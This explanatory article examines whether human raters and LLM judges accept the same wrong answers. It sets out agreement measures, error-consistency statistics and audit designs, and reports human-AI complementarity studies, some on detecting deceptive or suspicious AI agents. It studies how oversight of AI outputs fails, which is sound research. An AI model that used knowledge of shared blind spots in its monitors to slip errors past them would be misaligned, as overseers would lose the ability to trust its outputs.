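# Do human raters and LLM judges miss the same wrong answers?

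## Why agreement between people and LLM judges does not show that either is right

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text; ChatGPT and Claude both run on one. Developers need to know how good a model's replies are, but no simple program can grade replies to most open questions. Human raters did this grading for years. Because they are slow and expensive, developers now give much of the work to a second language model, called an LLM judge, which grades an answer or picks the better of two. Developers also use the judge's verdicts as rewards when they train new models, and some systems use them to choose which of several draft answers to show the user.

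People still play a part in grading, but often their role is to check the LLM judge. How useful that check is depends on whether they catch the wrong answers the judge accepts or accept them too.

### One wrong answer, two reviewers

Suppose someone asks a model for the average speed over a round trip in which a van drives 120 km to a depot at 40 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. The reply reasons that the two legs are equally long, so each speed counts equally and the average is the midpoint, 50 km/h. It then checks that 50 lies between 40 and 60. Every line reads well, but the step from equal distances to equal weights is wrong. The van spends three hours going out and two coming back, so it covers 240 km in five hours, and its average speed is 48 km/h.

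A plausible wrong answer is incorrect but has the marks of a correct one, such as fluent reasoning, detail or a confident tone. An LLM judge can check the steps of such an answer and accept it because the working is orderly and the arithmetic is correct. A person with many more answers to rate can accept it for the same reasons.

A reviewer misses an error by accepting a wrong answer and raises a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. Both terms require a ground truth, which is a correct label obtained independently of the reviewers under study (here, by dividing 240 by five). Both rates are needed to describe a reviewer, since someone who accepts everything never raises a false alarm but misses every error. The terms vary between fields. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on human checks of model answers, uses "false-positive rate" for the share of wrong answers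 that a person marks as correct, which is the miss rate, while in medicine a miss is called a false negative.

In a two-stage check, the LLM judge grades every answer and a person rechecks the ones it accepted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge catches 160 of them and misses 40. In a separate test on all 200, the person catches 140, or 70%. If the person also caught 70% of the 40 that the judge missed, 12 would remain. But the person may catch fewer of those 40, because people and LLM judges may tend to miss the same wrong answers.

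That conclusion assumes that the person catches the same share of the judge's misses as of wrong answers in general. But the person may be good at catching clumsy errors, which the judge catches anyway, and poor at catching polished ones. If they catch 130 of the 160 wrong answers the judge catches and only 10 of the 40 it misses, their score is still 70%, but 30 wrong answers get past both reviewers instead of 12. Someone who misses 60 wrong answers out of 200 could miss all 40 of the judge's misses or none of them. The number that get past both depends on how the second reviewer does on the wrong answers the first one let through, which a test on wrong answers in general does not measure.

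Medicine has long had this problem. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme in which only patients who test negative on a first test get a second one. If the two tests err independently, the share of infections that both miss is the product of their miss rates. If the tests are positively dependent, meaning that they tend to fail on the same patients, the second test catches a smaller share of the first one's misses than it would if they were independent. Either way, the second test adds some false alarms. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that the performance of a sequence depends on each test and on the dependence between them given the patient's true state, and that studies evaluating each test alone do not measure this dependence.

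### How LLM judges earned their standing

The early case for LLM judges rested on a different measure, agreement with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could replace human raters. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories ranging from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared the answers two at a time, and GPT-4 did the same. Agreement was how often GPT-4 and one human voted the same way on a randomly chosen question.

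On the first round of questions, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply, gave similar results. Zheng and colleagues concluded that an LLM judge is a scalable way to approximate human preferences.

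Agreement with people does show that an LLM judge is right when the question is which reply people prefer, because the right answer is whatever they prefer. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the "gold standard" for assessing these preferences.

The headline comparison between GPT-4 and people leaves out ties, which removes about a third of the votes, including every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. The 81% agreement between people also understates how well they do. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point this out and give a fairer ceiling of 90%, which is how often a single person agreed with the human majority. Agreement between GPT-4 and people also depended heavily on how easy the comparison was, rising from around 70%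 when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better.

On ten maths questions, each graded with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution that it had produced separately. One question asked for the total price of some books. GPT-4 correctly worked out the three parts as $100, $90 and $90, but then gave the total as $295, the figure in one of the two answers it was grading. It reached the correct total of $280 when it solved the problem without seeing those answers.

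Twenty trials with a 2023 model are weak evidence of how often today's judges miss wrong answers, but they do show that a paper can report both 85% agreement and many misses without contradiction. The study could not settle whether people would have missed the same answers. The raters could look at a reference solution on some maths and reasoning questions, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one preference score.

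When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues also showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. The researchers read this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better. It could also be a sign that a well-written justification persuades people whether or not it is true. Without a ground truth, both explanations fit the results, which is one reason to compare people and LLM judges on verdicts that each has reached alone.

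### What agreement leaves out

Trouble starts when the same yardstick moves from preference to correctness. When two reviewers give the same yes-or-no verdict on an answer, either both are right or both are wrong, and the agreement rate adds the two together. Here are two invented cases, each with 100 answers:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 25 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 8 |
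| Only the LLM judge right | 7 | 7 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Person's accuracy | 92% | 68% |

In case A, the judge grades well and so does its checker. In case B, a quarter of all verdicts are wrong and neither reviewer objects. The two cases can't be told apart from the two columns of verdicts alone.

More refined statistics do not solve this problem. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) recommend Scott's pi, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. This fixes a weakness of raw percentages, but Scott's pi still measures only how well the two sets of verdicts match. Thakur and colleagues treated human verdicts as ground truth, which is reasonable for trivia questions with lists of accepted answers, but even there they warned against relying too much on high agreement.

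Two people who guess at random will not agree 85% of the time on a balanced set of questions, so high agreement means that both reviewers are responding to the same thing. That might be the truth, or it might be the length of the answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between random error, which makes a measurement inconsistent, and systematic error, which pushes it the same way each time. Random error lowers agreement, but systematic error that two reviewers share raises it, so a shared bias looks like good performance. Chehbouni and colleagues add that early work on LLM judges relied mainly on convergent validity, the principle that a new measure is sound if it tracks an older one already validated. The older measure was human rating, and they doubt that anyone had validated it properly.

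Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that much of the research comparing LLM judges with human raters assumes that crowdsourced raters do not make mistakes. That assumption may be reasonable for easy questions, but it is probably wrong when raters have only a few minutes to assess a long proof or a piece of code.

A person's labeling errors can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a person rejects a tenth of the correct ones and accepts two fifths of the wrong ones. The person then wrongly rejects 80 answers and wrongly accepts 80, so they mark 800 as correct, which matches the true total even though 160 labels are wrong. An LLM judge that gave the same labels would agree with this person 100% of the time and repeat all 160 errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the general formula. If θ is the true share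 of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the person accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, then the person marks a share *r* = sθ + α(1 − θ) as correct. Anyone who treats the person's labels as the truth is estimating *r* instead of θ.

Agreement can also be high because most of the answers are correct. If 95 answers in 100 are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a flawless human rater 95% of the time but catches none of the wrong answers. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) calls this pattern "high agreement, low detection".

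Despite this, papers still make the 2023 argument. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a paper on summaries of meetings, states that a judge is "performing at human level" if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, is more cautious and warns that "reliability is not validity", but it then defines the validity of an LLM judge as its agreement with human annotators.

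Shared errors matter in practice because many pipelines send people only the disputed cases and accept the rest without review. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a system for labelling historical documents, calls the rate of errors accepted this way the "silent error rate". It proposes also sending human reviewers a random sample of the agreed cases. That helps to the extent that the reviewers do not share the error.

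Testing whether people and LLM judges are right requires a label that comes from neither. Tan and colleagues built such a test from difficult questions with known answers or automatic checks. They drew several responses to each question from a single strong model and kept the questions that had both right and wrong responses. Each test item pairs a correct response with an incorrect one in the same style. A judge that picks the incorrect response is wrong, even if a human rater would have picked it too. If people and LLM judges both grade these pairs, researchers can count the errors they share.

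### Three positions

Some researchers hold that people are an independent check on LLM judges. On this view, people and language models reach their judgements so differently that they should make different mistakes, and a person will catch much of what the judge misses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that where the mistakes differ, the two judgements together could be better than either alone.

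Other researchers expect the same wrong answers to fool both people and LLM judges. Tan and colleagues suspect that on hard questions raters favour whichever answer seems more plausible or is longer. Many models are also trained on human feedback, which rewards them for answers people rate highly. Zheng and colleagues gave this as a reason to trust GPT-4 as a surrogate for human raters, since such a model already tends to favour what people like. But if people rate some wrong answers highly, the judge may have learned to do the same.

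A third group accepts that people and models make different errors but doubts that anyone can use that difference yet. When a person and an LLM judge disagree, somebody has to decide which to believe, and a bad rule for deciding will overturn correct verdicts as readily as wrong ones. Shi and colleagues share this doubt. They call complementarity feasible but say that achieving it remains an open challenge.

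Part of this dispute is about measuring how much worse people do on the wrong answers a judge misses than on wrong answers in general. The rest is about causes and remedies. If length, a confident tone and fluent reasoning sway both people and models, their shared misses should cluster on answers with those features. But two unrelated reviewers can also miss the same error because the item is hard, and then the remedy is more expertise rather than a different kind of reviewer. A second language model could also do the second review, and it costs far less than a person, so people have to do better than a second model, not just better than no second review. It is also unclear how long any human advantage would last once developers train models to satisfy the judges and raters start asking an AI for help with the rating.

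## How to measure whether human review adds independent signal

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers that she knows are wrong. An LLM judge grades all of them, and each answer also goes to one human reviewer, who can't see the judge's verdict. The judge misses 200 wrong answers, and the reviewers miss 300, including 130 that the judge also missed.

| | People miss | People catch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
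| Judge misses | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Judge catches | 170 | 630 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but a real study of shared misses has to fill in a table like this one. The statistics researchers report summarize its four inner cells in different ways.

### How people do on the answers the judge let through

The conditional miss rate is the share of the judge's misses that people also miss. Here it is 130 out of 200, or 65%. People miss 30% of wrong answers overall and 21% of the ones the judge caught (170 out of 800). If the errors were independent, all three rates would be 30%.

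For a two-stage check, the most useful number is how many of the judge's misses people catch. Here they catch 70 of 200, half of the 140 expected from their overall score.

Catching 70 of the 200 wrong answers doesn't yet show that the reviewers add signal, because someone who rejected 35% of answers at random would also catch about 70. Whether the reviewers do better than chance depends on how often they reject correct answers that the judge accepted.

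Suppose the judge accepted 4,000 answers, of which 3,800 were correct. Rejecting 35% of them at random would remove, on average, 1,330 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, so 5% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. If human reviewers also reject 70 wrong answers but only 190 correct ones (5%), the share of wrong answers falls to 3.5%. Reviewers can therefore be useful even when their errors overlap heavily with the judge's, but the developer can find this out only if her audit includes correct answers.

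The joint miss rate is the share of all wrong answers that both the human reviewers and the judge miss, which here is 13%. If their errors were independent, it would be 20% × 30% = 6%. Users of the answers care most about the joint miss rate, but it is a poor measure of what human review adds. If the judge misses only 2% of wrong answers, the joint miss rate can't exceed 2%, even if the human reviewers catch nothing.

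### Boiling the overlap down to one number

The excess joint error is the joint miss rate minus the rate expected if the errors were independent, here 0.13 − 0.06 = 0.07. Shi and colleagues use it in their work on combining human and AI judgements, and note that it equals the covariance of the two error records, a standard measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together.

Excess joint error directly reduces the share of wrong answers that people catch after the judge misses them. With independent errors, people would have caught 14% of all the wrong answers this way (70% of the 20% that the judge missed). They caught 7%, and the 7-point difference is the excess joint error. Shi and colleagues derive the same identity for what they call opportunity, the share of items on which the person is right and the model is wrong.

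An excess of 0.07 is large if both reviewers rarely err and modest if they err often. The phi coefficient adjusts for this by dividing the excess by a figure that reflects how much each record varies:

φ = 0.07 / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.38

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average phi of 0.39 between pairs of LLM judges, so a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent votes.

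Phi is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two records are identical, but it could not have reached 1 in this audit. People miss 300 answers and the judge misses 200, so people miss at least 100 answers that the judge catches. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, a paper on medical testing, gives the upper limit on the covariance as the smaller of the two catch rates minus their product. With catch rates of 80% and 70%, that limit is 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14, so phi can't exceed 0.76.

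This ceiling drops as the judge improves relative to the people. If a better judge misses only 50 of the 1,000 wrong answers, and people still miss 300, including all 50 of those, human review now catches nothing that the judge missed. Phi is 0.35, slightly lower than before, so anyone who tracked phi alone would think the people had become a little more independent.

Like Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance, and it has the same weakness when researchers apply it to the verdicts themselves. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) instead applied it to records of who was right or wrong on each item, and called the result error consistency.

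In the audit, the two records match on 76% of the answers: both miss 13% and both catch 63%. Chance alone would produce 62% agreement. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.76 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.37. Kappa and phi are equal when two reviewers have the same miss rate.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image-recognition networks see the way people do by having both sort the same altered pictures into 16 categories, such as dog or chair. On two of the three sets of pictures, kappa between people and networks was close to zero, even though people erred on many of the same pictures as other people, and networks overlapped with one another even more. They concluded that the networks probably used a different strategy from people, but cautioned that two different procedures can produce the same output. A high kappa between people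 and LLM judges would therefore not prove that they reason alike.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa using a model in which one reviewer copies another's hit or miss some of the time and otherwise errs independently. If both have the same error rate, kappa equals the share of results copied. If the rates differ, kappa has to be adjusted for the mismatch. By their formula, people would have to copy the judge's result on 44% of the wrong answers to produce the overlap in the audit. That is also the difference between how often people miss a wrong answer when the judge misses it (65%) and when the judge catches it (21%). The copying is hypothetical, and the figure depends on which reviewer is assumed to copy. If the judge copied the people, 33% would be enough.

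The odds ratio compares the odds that people miss an answer the judge missed, 130 to 70, with the odds that they miss one the judge caught, 170 to 630. The first odds are 6.9 times the second. Unequal miss rates don't cap the odds ratio, so it is the fairest of these measures for comparing audits with different judges. But it is unstable when one cell is nearly empty. People also miss all 50 of the answers the better judge above misses, so the odds ratio there is infinite. If people caught one of them, it would fall to about 137.

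| Measure | In the audit | If errors were independent | Highest possible at these miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional miss rate | 65% | 30% | 100% |
| Joint miss rate | 13% | 6% | 20% |
| Excess joint error | 0.07 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Phi | 0.38 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Kappa on errors | 0.37 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Odds ratio | 6.9 | 1 | No limit |

Every measure here except the odds ratio is halfway between its value under independence and its value at the greatest overlap the miss rates allow. The phi of 0.38 and the conditional miss rate of 65% describe the same four counts, although the first sounds mild and the second alarming. A study that reports the counts is more useful than one that reports only a single coefficient, because readers can calculate all six measures from the counts.

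These statistics treat all errors alike, so two models that pick different wrong options on a multiple-choice question still count as consistent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and use a measure that counts such cases as disagreements. With yes-or-no verdicts there is only one way to be wrong, so their measure reduces to kappa on errors.

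In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one set of four-option questions the average was 60%, compared with about 33% expected by chance. This is a good test of whether models pick the same distractor, but it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts it would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

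### Why wrong and correct answers need separate analysis

Many studies put misses and false alarms into one record. That alone can make independent reviewers look dependent.

Pooling wrong and correct answers can make two reviewers' errors look correlated even when they are independent within each group. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, and both review the same 2,000 wrong answers and 2,000 correct ones. Each misses 800 wrong answers, and both miss the same 320, as expected if their errors are independent. Each rejects 100 correct answers, and both reject the same 5, also as expected. Across all 4,000 answers, each reviewer errs on 900, or 22.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would err on about 5.1%. Instead, both err on 325, or 8.1%, which gives a correlation (phi) of 0.18.

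The only thing these reviewers share is that both find wrong answers harder to judge than correct ones. If one has erred, the answer was probably wrong, so the other is more likely to have erred too. Mixing easy and hard answers inflates phi in the same way.

In general, pooling adds an extra term to the average excess joint error within the two groups:

w(1 − w)(m₁ − f₁)(m₂ − f₂)

Here w is the share of answers that are wrong, m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates, and f₁ and f₂ are the false-alarm rates. In the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.031, which accounts for all of the apparent overlap.

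The term can also be negative. If one of these lenient reviewers is paired with a harsh one who misses 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, the pooled phi is −0.10 even when their errors are independent within each group. A researcher could mistake that for evidence that the two make up for each other's weaknesses.

Medical statisticians such as Fanshawe and colleagues avoid the problem by computing one phi coefficient for patients who have the disease and another for patients who don't.

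AI research often pools all items into a single figure. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of how well people and AI models detect synthetic legal evidence, correlated right-or-wrong records across all 999 images together. Correlations were 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models. Pooling could account for part of this difference. Suppose half the images were fake and half genuine, and two models each accepted 90% of the fakes as genuine and rejected 2% of the genuine images. Their pooled correlation would be 0.78 even if their errors were independent within each half. Separate coefficients for fake and genuine images would show how much of the difference comes from models failing on the same particular fakes.

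### What the verdicts reveal without an answer key

Suppose the developer doesn't know which answers are wrong. She investigates every answer that either the human raters or the LLM judge flagged and confirms 870 errors: 630 that both caught, 170 that only the judge caught and 70 that only the human raters caught. She hasn't checked the answers that both accepted, so she doesn't know how many of those are wrong.

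Epidemiologists use a standard method called capture-recapture for the same problem when they count deaths from incomplete registers. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compared official records with church records. If *a* deaths appear in both lists, *b* only in the first and *c* only in the second, the estimated number missing from both is *bc*/*a*.

For the audit, the estimate is 170 × 70 / 630, or about 19 errors missed by both, but the true number is 130. The estimate depends on people being as good at finding the errors the judge missed as the ones it caught. They caught 79% of the errors the judge caught, so if that rate held for the errors it missed, the 70 they found there would be 79% of the total, and 19 would remain.

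The method fails because it assumes independence, which is what the developer wanted to test. The true number of shared misses is the estimate multiplied by the odds ratio (about 19 × 6.9), so the estimate falls further short as the reviewers' misses overlap more. The method also understates both miss rates, giving 10% instead of 20% for the judge and 21% instead of 30% for the people.

Dependence between sources is a known problem in work with registers. The Bohol researchers merged two official sources because each depended heavily on the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that positive dependence leads to an underestimate, and that assessing the dependence between sources always requires at least one more source. In an audit of answers, a third reviewer could serve as that extra source, but not if that reviewer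 misses the same wrong answers.

Some conclusions don't require labels. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two reviewers who give opposite verdicts can't both be right. In the audit, the judge and the people disagree on 240 of the 1,000 answers, so their error rates must add up to at least 24%. The actual total is 50%, because each of the 130 shared misses adds two errors but no disagreement.

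Sometimes the reviewers' totals alone limit how accurate they can all be. If one reviewer accepts 900 of 1,000 answers and another accepts 300, they must disagree on at least 600, so they can't both be right more than 70% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this reasoning to build an alarm. It goes through every possible mix of true labels and checks whether all the judges could meet a required standard under it. If no mix allows that, at least one judge falls short. The alarm can't identify which one, and he acknowledges that it gives no warning when all the judges agree on a mistake.

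Statistical models can go further, but they need added assumptions because the verdicts alone don't determine all the unknowns. Two reviewers' verdicts on unlabelled answers produce four counts, only three of which can vary independently once the total is fixed. There are seven unknowns: the share of wrong answers, two miss rates, two false-alarm rates, and two dependence terms, one for wrong answers and one for correct answers.

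A common approach in medicine, dating back to Hui and Walter, sets the dependence terms to zero and adds data from other populations. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* warns that setting these terms to zero is reasonable only if the tests rest on different biology, as a genetic test and a visual examination of tissue do. We don't yet know whether a human reader and a language model differ in a comparable way, and a statistical model that assumes they do can't help us find out.

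Paying for a few labels is simpler. Of the 4,000 answers that the judge accepted, people reject 70 wrong ones and 190 correct ones, leaving 3,740 that both accepted. If the developer has a random 300 of these checked properly, she can expect to find about ten wrong ones. That would put the number of shared misses between roughly 60 and 230, which is a crude estimate but enough to rule out 19.

The sample has to be random. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on grading AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities. It also warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the material it reads, so rates measured on one system's work may not hold for another's.

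### How many misses an audit needs

Only the wrong answers that the judge missed count toward the conditional miss rate. In an audit with 1,000 wrong answers, the 65% estimate is based on the 200 that the judge missed, so its 95% margin of error is about 7 points. With only 20 judge misses, the margin would be about 21 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 86%. That would still be enough to reject independence, since people miss only 30% overall, but the developer wouldn't know whether her reviewers catch more than half of the judge's misses or only one in seven. Milder overlap takes more data to detect. To measure a conditional miss rate of 40% to within 5 points, she would need about 370 judge misses.

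Better judges make it harder to measure whether human review adds independent signal, because they leave fewer misses to study. If a fifth of all answers are wrong and the judge misses a fifth of those, 5,000 labelled answers contain 200 judge misses. If a tenth are wrong and the judge misses one in 20 of those, finding 200 misses takes 40,000 labelled answers.

When a program can check the answers, labeling them costs little and human ratings are the main expense. The developer can first find the wrong answers the LLM judge accepted, then ask people to rate all of those plus a random sample of the other answers. The set people rate should include plenty of correct answers, because reviewers who notice that nearly everything is wrong may start rejecting more.

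Kappa estimates are noisy as well. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of reviewers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items. When they reanalysed two well-known benchmarks that compare image-recognition models with people, the general difference between humans and machines held up, but many of the differences between individual models did not. Their resampled estimates of kappa were also too low when there were few items and the reviewers were very accurate, so a small audit of good reviewers can make them look more independent than they are.

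The number of raters matters as much as the number of answers. In the study by Shi and colleagues, 11 people supplied all the unassisted ratings for one dataset of 640 items. If one or two of them were unusually careless or expert, having the same people rate more items would not correct for it.

Many studies also use a human committee, in which several people judge the same answer separately and the most common verdict counts. Voting can lower the overall miss rate while raising the share of the judge's misses that humans also miss. Suppose each person has a 65% chance of missing an answer the judge missed and a 21% chance of missing one the judge caught, and that three people vote independently. The majority then misses 72% of the first group and 12% of the second. The overall miss rate falls from 30% to 24%, but the committee catches fewer of the judge's misses than one person would. The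 effect would differ if some of the judge's misses were much easier for people to catch than others, but a committee's conditional miss rate would still not be a measure of a single reviewer's.

Committees of different sizes aren't comparable either. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues' unassisted committees had about seven ratings per question, including leftovers from an earlier collection, while the committees with AI help had about three. The extra votes made the unassisted committees look better. Once the researchers removed the extra ratings, the committees with AI help did better.

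### What can serve as ground truth

All of this depends on labels that come from neither reviewer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct a judge's scores for its errors, which it estimates by comparing the judge with "true labels from human evaluators". That comparison is reasonable when people are nearly always right, or when the aim is only to predict what they would say.

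A study of shared misses can't use human verdicts as the answer key, because people would then be right by definition. Their miss rate and conditional miss rate would both be zero. Kappa on errors would also be zero, as Klein and colleagues prove for any comparison in which exactly one side is perfect. A reader could mistake that zero for proof that people and the judge err independently.

Having a second group of people label the audit solves only part of the problem, because the wrong answers that are best at fooling people are also the most likely to be labeled correct. Suppose experts label the audit, and half of the 130 answers that fooled both reviewers fool the experts too. Those 65 answers enter the key as correct and drop out of the count. The developer then counts 935 wrong answers, of which the judge misses 135, the people miss 235 and both miss 65. The conditional miss rate falls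 from 65% to 48%, and phi falls from 0.38 to 0.22.

Mistakes in the other direction can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose the judge and the human raters have the original miss rates but err independently, so only 60 wrong answers get past both. If the set also includes 50 correct answers that the key marks as wrong, both reviewers rightly accept them, and the developer records 50 more shared misses. The conditional miss rate is then 44%, against an overall human miss rate of 33%, and phi is 0.13.

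*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 items on which one automatic grader was confident and wrong. Three LLM judges repeated its errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. But of the 72 errors from some of the test sets, only five were on items where the human raters had been unanimous. The paper considers two explanations: the same wording may have led all the graders to the same answer, and some of the apparent repeats may reflect disagreement among the raters. If the second is right, part of the overlap would come from faulty labels.

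Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and rejected any that relied on unvalidated LLM judges. This screen is sensible, but in the example above, 50 bad labels out of 1,050 were enough to produce a spurious phi.

An accurate label can also mislead if it covers less than the judge was asked to check. This happened in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), which tested whether LLM judges are more lenient toward answers written by the same model. For each of 300 questions with source passages, a language model changed one fact in the passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise. Three models answered from the altered passages, and the same three judged every answer against the originals, with instructions to flag any factual error. The answer key came from a separate step in which one of the three,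 OpenAI's GPT-5.4, recorded only whether each answer repeated the planted error.

On the 275 questions that passed all of Selvam and Ghosh's checks, the judges raised 209 flags against answers that had not repeated the planted falsehood. These flags all counted as false alarms under the key. A person then reviewed 25 of them, and none proved to be a genuine false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the key was mistaken, and one was unclear. One correctly flagged answer, for example, avoided a planted claim about the SEC, the US financial regulator, but credited the SEC with a change in lease accounting that the passages attributed to another body.

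The apparent misses were genuine more often, in six of the nine cases the reviewer examined. If human raters had also accepted the other three answers, an audit could have counted them as shared misses even though the error was in the answer key.

A single adjudicator did this checking, on cases that Selvam and Ghosh chose to cover different kinds of answer, so the results don't show how often judges raise false alarms in general. But they suggest that labels need checking where they matter most, which in the invented audit is the 130 answers in the top left cell. Someone who has a reference solution and doesn't know how the judge or the reviewers voted should confirm that these answers are wrong before the developer concludes that both missed the errors.

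## The case that people catch what LLM judges miss

Language models learn from text, while people also learn from running a household, being cheated and living among other people. This is one reason to expect people to catch some of a model's errors even when the model is more accurate overall.

The best evidence for this view comes from three linked studies. Rishub Jain, who works on human oversight of AI, was a lead researcher on all three, and each builds on the one before, so together they are weaker evidence than three studies by unrelated teams. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check the same factual claims. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, covered a wider range of tasks, from reading comprehension to spotting manipulative AI assistants. Shi and colleagues focused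 on tasks that matter for AI safety.

| | Fact-checks (October 2025) | Mixed tasks (May 2026) | Safety tasks (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,918 | 1,586 | 3,957 |
| Raters | 475 | 420 | 416 |
| Models | A Google DeepMind fact-checker | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| Correct labels | Other human raters | Mostly benchmark answer keys | Expert labels and answer keys |

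All the raters came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and few were experts in what they were judging. In each study, some raters got no AI help from the researchers, but they may still have used AI on their own. Xu and colleagues let raters use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, and Shi and colleagues banned outside help on only one dataset.

### How often people are right when the model is wrong

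Shi and colleagues used committees of three people. Across all 3,957 items, the committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3% of the time. Here is how their results overlap:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The opportunity, the share of items on which only the people are right, is 12.7%. The risk, the share on which taking the human answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one, is 15.5%. Oracle selection is a hypothetical rule that picks the correct source whenever either is correct. It would be right on 78.0% of items (the LLM judge's 65.3% plus the 12.7% opportunity), the ceiling for any method that chooses between the two answers. Its gain over the better single source is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. The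 figures for Gemini are similar, with an opportunity of 13.2%, a risk of 14.2% and a ceiling of 76.6%.

People corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors, which a developer who relied on Sonnet alone would have missed. That is a lot for online raters who were less accurate than Sonnet overall, and it is the strongest figure in favour of human review.

But people also erred on 63% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with 37.5% of all items and 24% of the ones Sonnet got right. If the errors were independent, the opportunity (the share of all items that Sonnet got wrong and people got right) would be 21.7% instead of 12.7%. The 9-point difference is the excess joint error, and phi is 0.39. The invented audit above happens to have almost the same overlap.

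Mixing easy and hard datasets explains little of this overlap. On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, the opportunity was 12.1%, but it would have been about 19.6% if errors had been independent within each dataset.

### A right answer can be a lucky one

Some of these tasks have only two possible answers, so a coin toss would correct half of the model's errors. As in the audit, what matters is whether people contradict the model more often when it is wrong than when it is right. These rates follow from the accuracy figures that Shi and colleagues report for Sonnet and unassisted committees on the test items:

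| Dataset and question | People contradict Sonnet when it is wrong | People contradict Sonnet when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench: should a household robot carry out this task? | 46% | 5% |
| SHADE-Arena: is this AI agent behaving suspiciously? | 52% | 36% |
| Liar's Bench: is the assistant's last message deceptive? | 28% | 31% |
| AttuneBench: which of two replies did the user prefer? | 36% | 45% |

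On SafeAgentBench, the committee's disagreement with Sonnet is strong evidence that Sonnet is wrong. On Liar's Bench, disagreement is not evidence of a mistake, because people disagree with Sonnet about as often when it is right as when it is wrong. On AttuneBench, people disagree with Sonnet more often when it is right, but the raters there had not seen the earlier conversation that the original user had.

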